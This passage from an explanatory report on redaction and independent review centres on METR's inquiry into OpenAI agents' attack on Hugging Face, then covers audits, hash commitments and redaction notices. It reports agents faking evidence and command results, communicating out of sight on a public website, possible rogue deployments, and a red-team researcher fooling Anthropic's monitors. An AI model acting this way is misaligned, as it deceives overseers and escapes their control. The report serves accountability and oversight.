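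The seven questions covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test had contributed to the behavior. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is fair, though the answer could shift some blame to the makers of the test. The terms excluded whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

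Casar (2026), the Texas congressman who had asked OpenAI for its logs, wrote that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". Comments on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* were harsher. One commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite METR next time. Another thought the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow, and objected that the team had used one of the models involved in the attack to analyze the transcripts.

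METR conceded much of this. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to review the text, because there was too much for people to read in the time available. That model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied. The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model that made up the other 95%, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and didn't check its claims.

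METR admits in a footnote that it was aware a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences it softened.

The critics are right that METR lacked the independence of an accident investigator. The NTSB decides what to examine, and the companies it works with cannot veto what it publishes. Still, OpenAI let METR publish many embarrassing details, including the number of agents involved and their attempts to fake evidence, and it provided more data when METR showed that the first set was inadequate. The report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, but it contains little about how OpenAI behaved.

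The choice of dates soon proved important. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to OpenAI on September 9 that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by self-identified OpenAI agents on an abandoned German website. The agents had apparently used the site to communicate for weeks, and the researchers suggested that OpenAI had known by June. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had given METR and Redwood any data about the site, and whether it had refused them anything. Checking METR's redactions could not have uncovered the posts, which outsiders found because the agents had left them in public.

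### What METR wants next time

About a month before its report came out, METR proposed how such investigations should work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that independent researchers would lead the inquiry or review it in depth. They would have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior. They would also search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, retrain models without parts of that data to see which parts caused the problem. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggested a narrower early inquiry to establish the basic facts.

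In August METR got the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but it had no access to the main model and didn't study the training data. This roughly matches the narrow early inquiry METR had described, but not the longer one that was to follow.

A longer inquiry would still need OpenAI's consent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) makes the same case, citing Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft maker limited a crash investigation in this way.

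### How METR negotiated other reviews

METR has worked under several sets of terms, and comparing them shows which best protect a reviewer's judgement. Its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) assessed the danger of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used those models. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

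The redactions came out of a two-step process. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report of more than 300 pages about all four, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on negotiating the agreements. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* adds that the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in the public report.

Some of the published evidence is unflattering to the companies. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. But readers can't know what evidence the companies refused to release. Some of the 44 incidents METR documented also came from the companies' private reports,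 which could include only what the companies had noticed and chosen to share.

Anthropic had stronger powers over another review, which METR finished at about the same time. It examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact the review or veto it entirely. Anthropic did neither, but METR wants to get rid of such vetoes in future.

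| METR's review | What the company could block | What METR could tell readers regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research-automation argument (May 2026) | Any sensitive detail, or the whole review | That it was doing the review, and whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
| *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) | Its own non-public evidence | Evidence that was already public |
| Hugging Face incident (August 2026) | Any non-public information | The general scope and terms |

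METR was allowed to say that it was reviewing Anthropic's argument, which limited the effect of Anthropic's veto over the review. If Anthropic had used the veto, readers would have known that a review was missing and could have inferred that it was unfavorable. If the review had been secret, they would not have known that anything was withheld, as with the unlisted tests in Dye's model.

The same review shows that an outsider can find problems a summary doesn't reveal. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff on whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none believed it met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR called the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. It also pointed out that the lowest answer available was "<50% chance", which is a weak basis for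 calling a risk very low. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence.

Reviewers can check redactions most directly when they have both versions of a document. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR also discussed the redactions in the public version, which left out five passages. In an earlier pilot review, METR had also read both versions and commented on Anthropic's decisions. Readers learn from such a review that someone outside the company considers the cuts reasonable, but they don't learn what was cut.

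### Legislators, inspectors and auditors

Officials can sometimes demand what a company or agency won't publish. FOIA's exemptions don't allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, but in practice agencies treat this as a right of committees, not of every member. Private companies have even less reason to comply with a member's letter. Casar wrote to OpenAI on August 10, and the company replied on August 31, referring him to its published reports without providing the logs. Casar called this insufficient and set a new deadline. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* describes an inquiry by Republican senator Josh Hawley, on behalf of a Senate subcommittee, with answers to 16 questions due by October 1.

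A subpoena is stronger than a letter because a company that ignores a subpoena can end up in court. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks could also let the state's lawyers obtain internal records and question staff under oath, although a judge may order both sides to keep the material confidential. Officials can learn a lot about what happened in these ways, but the public benefits only if they publish what they learn, and legislators may publish only the parts that suit them.

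Each large federal agency has an inspector general, who can generally read all its records. The Commerce Department's inspector general could, for example, compare the test results that the government's AI testing center has stopped publishing with the reasons officials gave for the halt. A report on that comparison could show whether the halt concealed bad results. But inspectors general have no general power over AI developers, and the president can remove inspectors general, as Trump did with about 17 in January 2025.

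Auditors would make this kind of checking routine. California adopted laws on AI auditors and on verification bodies in September 2026. The law on verification bodies, SB 813, provides a framework for independent verification organizations to check AI developers (CSIS, *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*). In July, six House members from both parties proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026).

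Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters reported in early December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31. The first auditors may therefore start work before there are agreed standards to measure the companies against.

Financial auditing is a precedent. An auditor reads a company's private ledgers and publishes a short opinion on whether its accounts give a fair picture, and investors rely on the opinion without seeing the ledgers. The company pays the auditor, which creates some of the same pressure that METR described. But financial auditors work to common standards, and regulators can punish them for careless work. An AI audit adds little to the company's own claims if the company picks the questions, pays the auditor and approves the text. Readers can check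 whether the auditor is free to choose what to examine and to publish a bad opinion over the company's objection.

### Committing to a hidden text

An agency can also let readers check later that it has not rewritten a withheld text. It uses a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short code. The same document always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. The agency publishes the code while the text is still withheld. Once it releases the text, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches.

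A toy version shows how this works. Suppose the agency wants to withhold the number of accounts the agent reached, 312, until the decision. It picks a secret random number, called a *salt*, say 58. It then follows these steps:

1. It joins the salt and the count to make 58312.
2. It squares this and divides by 9,973, which leaves a remainder of 4,967.
3. It publishes 4,967.

After the decision, the agency reveals 58 and 312, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If it claimed that the count had been 340, the same salt would give 79, and readers would know that something had changed.

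The salt stops people from guessing the secret. Without it, a journalist could run every count from 1 to 10,000 through the calculation and see which one produced the published code. A real salt is a long string of random characters, so nobody can try every possible salt.

The toy calculation is easy to cheat because it has fewer than 10,000 possible results. To change its story, an agency could search for another salt that fits, and 417 works because 417340 also leaves a remainder of 4,967. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. Because Anthropic and OpenAI haven't disclosed which algorithms their December 2026 findings affect, a cautious agency could publish codes from two different functions.

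The agency should give each withheld passage its own salt and code, because readers could check a single code for the whole report only once every passage was public. With separate codes, the agency could release the policy options in August and withhold a description of an unfixed flaw until the following year, and readers could check each passage as it came out.

A matching code proves that the agency had this exact text when it published the code, but not that the text was true or complete. If staff counted 312 accounts and later found 28 more, the code for the original text would still match. The agency may also have left out the worst facts before calculating the code. It could even prepare two versions with different conclusions, publish a code for each, and later reveal only the convenient one. To prevent this, it should list every code in one public register, with a description of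 the document, so that readers will notice if a document is never released.

Codes and outside reviewers work well together. OpenAI could have published a code for each of the 1,300 transcripts it gave METR. If it later released some of them to Congress or the public, anyone could confirm that they were the files METR had read. The codes would match even where the agents had faked command results, so someone would still have to look for those.

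### What a redaction notice should state

Agencies that release part of a record under FOIA generally have to mark, at each deletion, how much they removed and which exemption they used. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as they can. Neither rule requires organizations to tell readers whether anyone outside has looked at the missing text, or when they will look at it again themselves.

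METR's notices cover some of this. For example, when OpenAI reviewed METR's evaluation of GPT-5, METR staff member Sato listed what had been removed: details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato added that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. The notice gives the kind of material and the name of the checker, but not how much was cut or when the cuts will be reconsidered.

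A minimum notice would give the amount removed, the ground for each removal, who checked it, and the date of the next review. For the coding-agent report it could read:

> We removed three passages, about 400 of 6,000 words. We withheld two for security because they describe a flaw that the cloud provider has not yet fixed, and one to protect deliberation because it sets out options for our response. The inspector general's office read the full text, agreed with these grounds, and found that the removed passages do not contradict what we have published. It did not check our figures against the developer's logs. We will review the security passages on March 1 and publish the options 30 business days after our decision.

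A redaction notice should state how much was removed, because a general statement that a report "contains redactions" could mean three missing words or three missing chapters. The reason it gives should be specific enough for readers to notice when it no longer applies, for instance because a cloud provider has announced a repair. The notice should also state what the checker did not examine, since readers will otherwise assume that the checker examined everything. If the agency keeps a passage closed after the review date, it should publish a new notice with a new date and a fresh reason.
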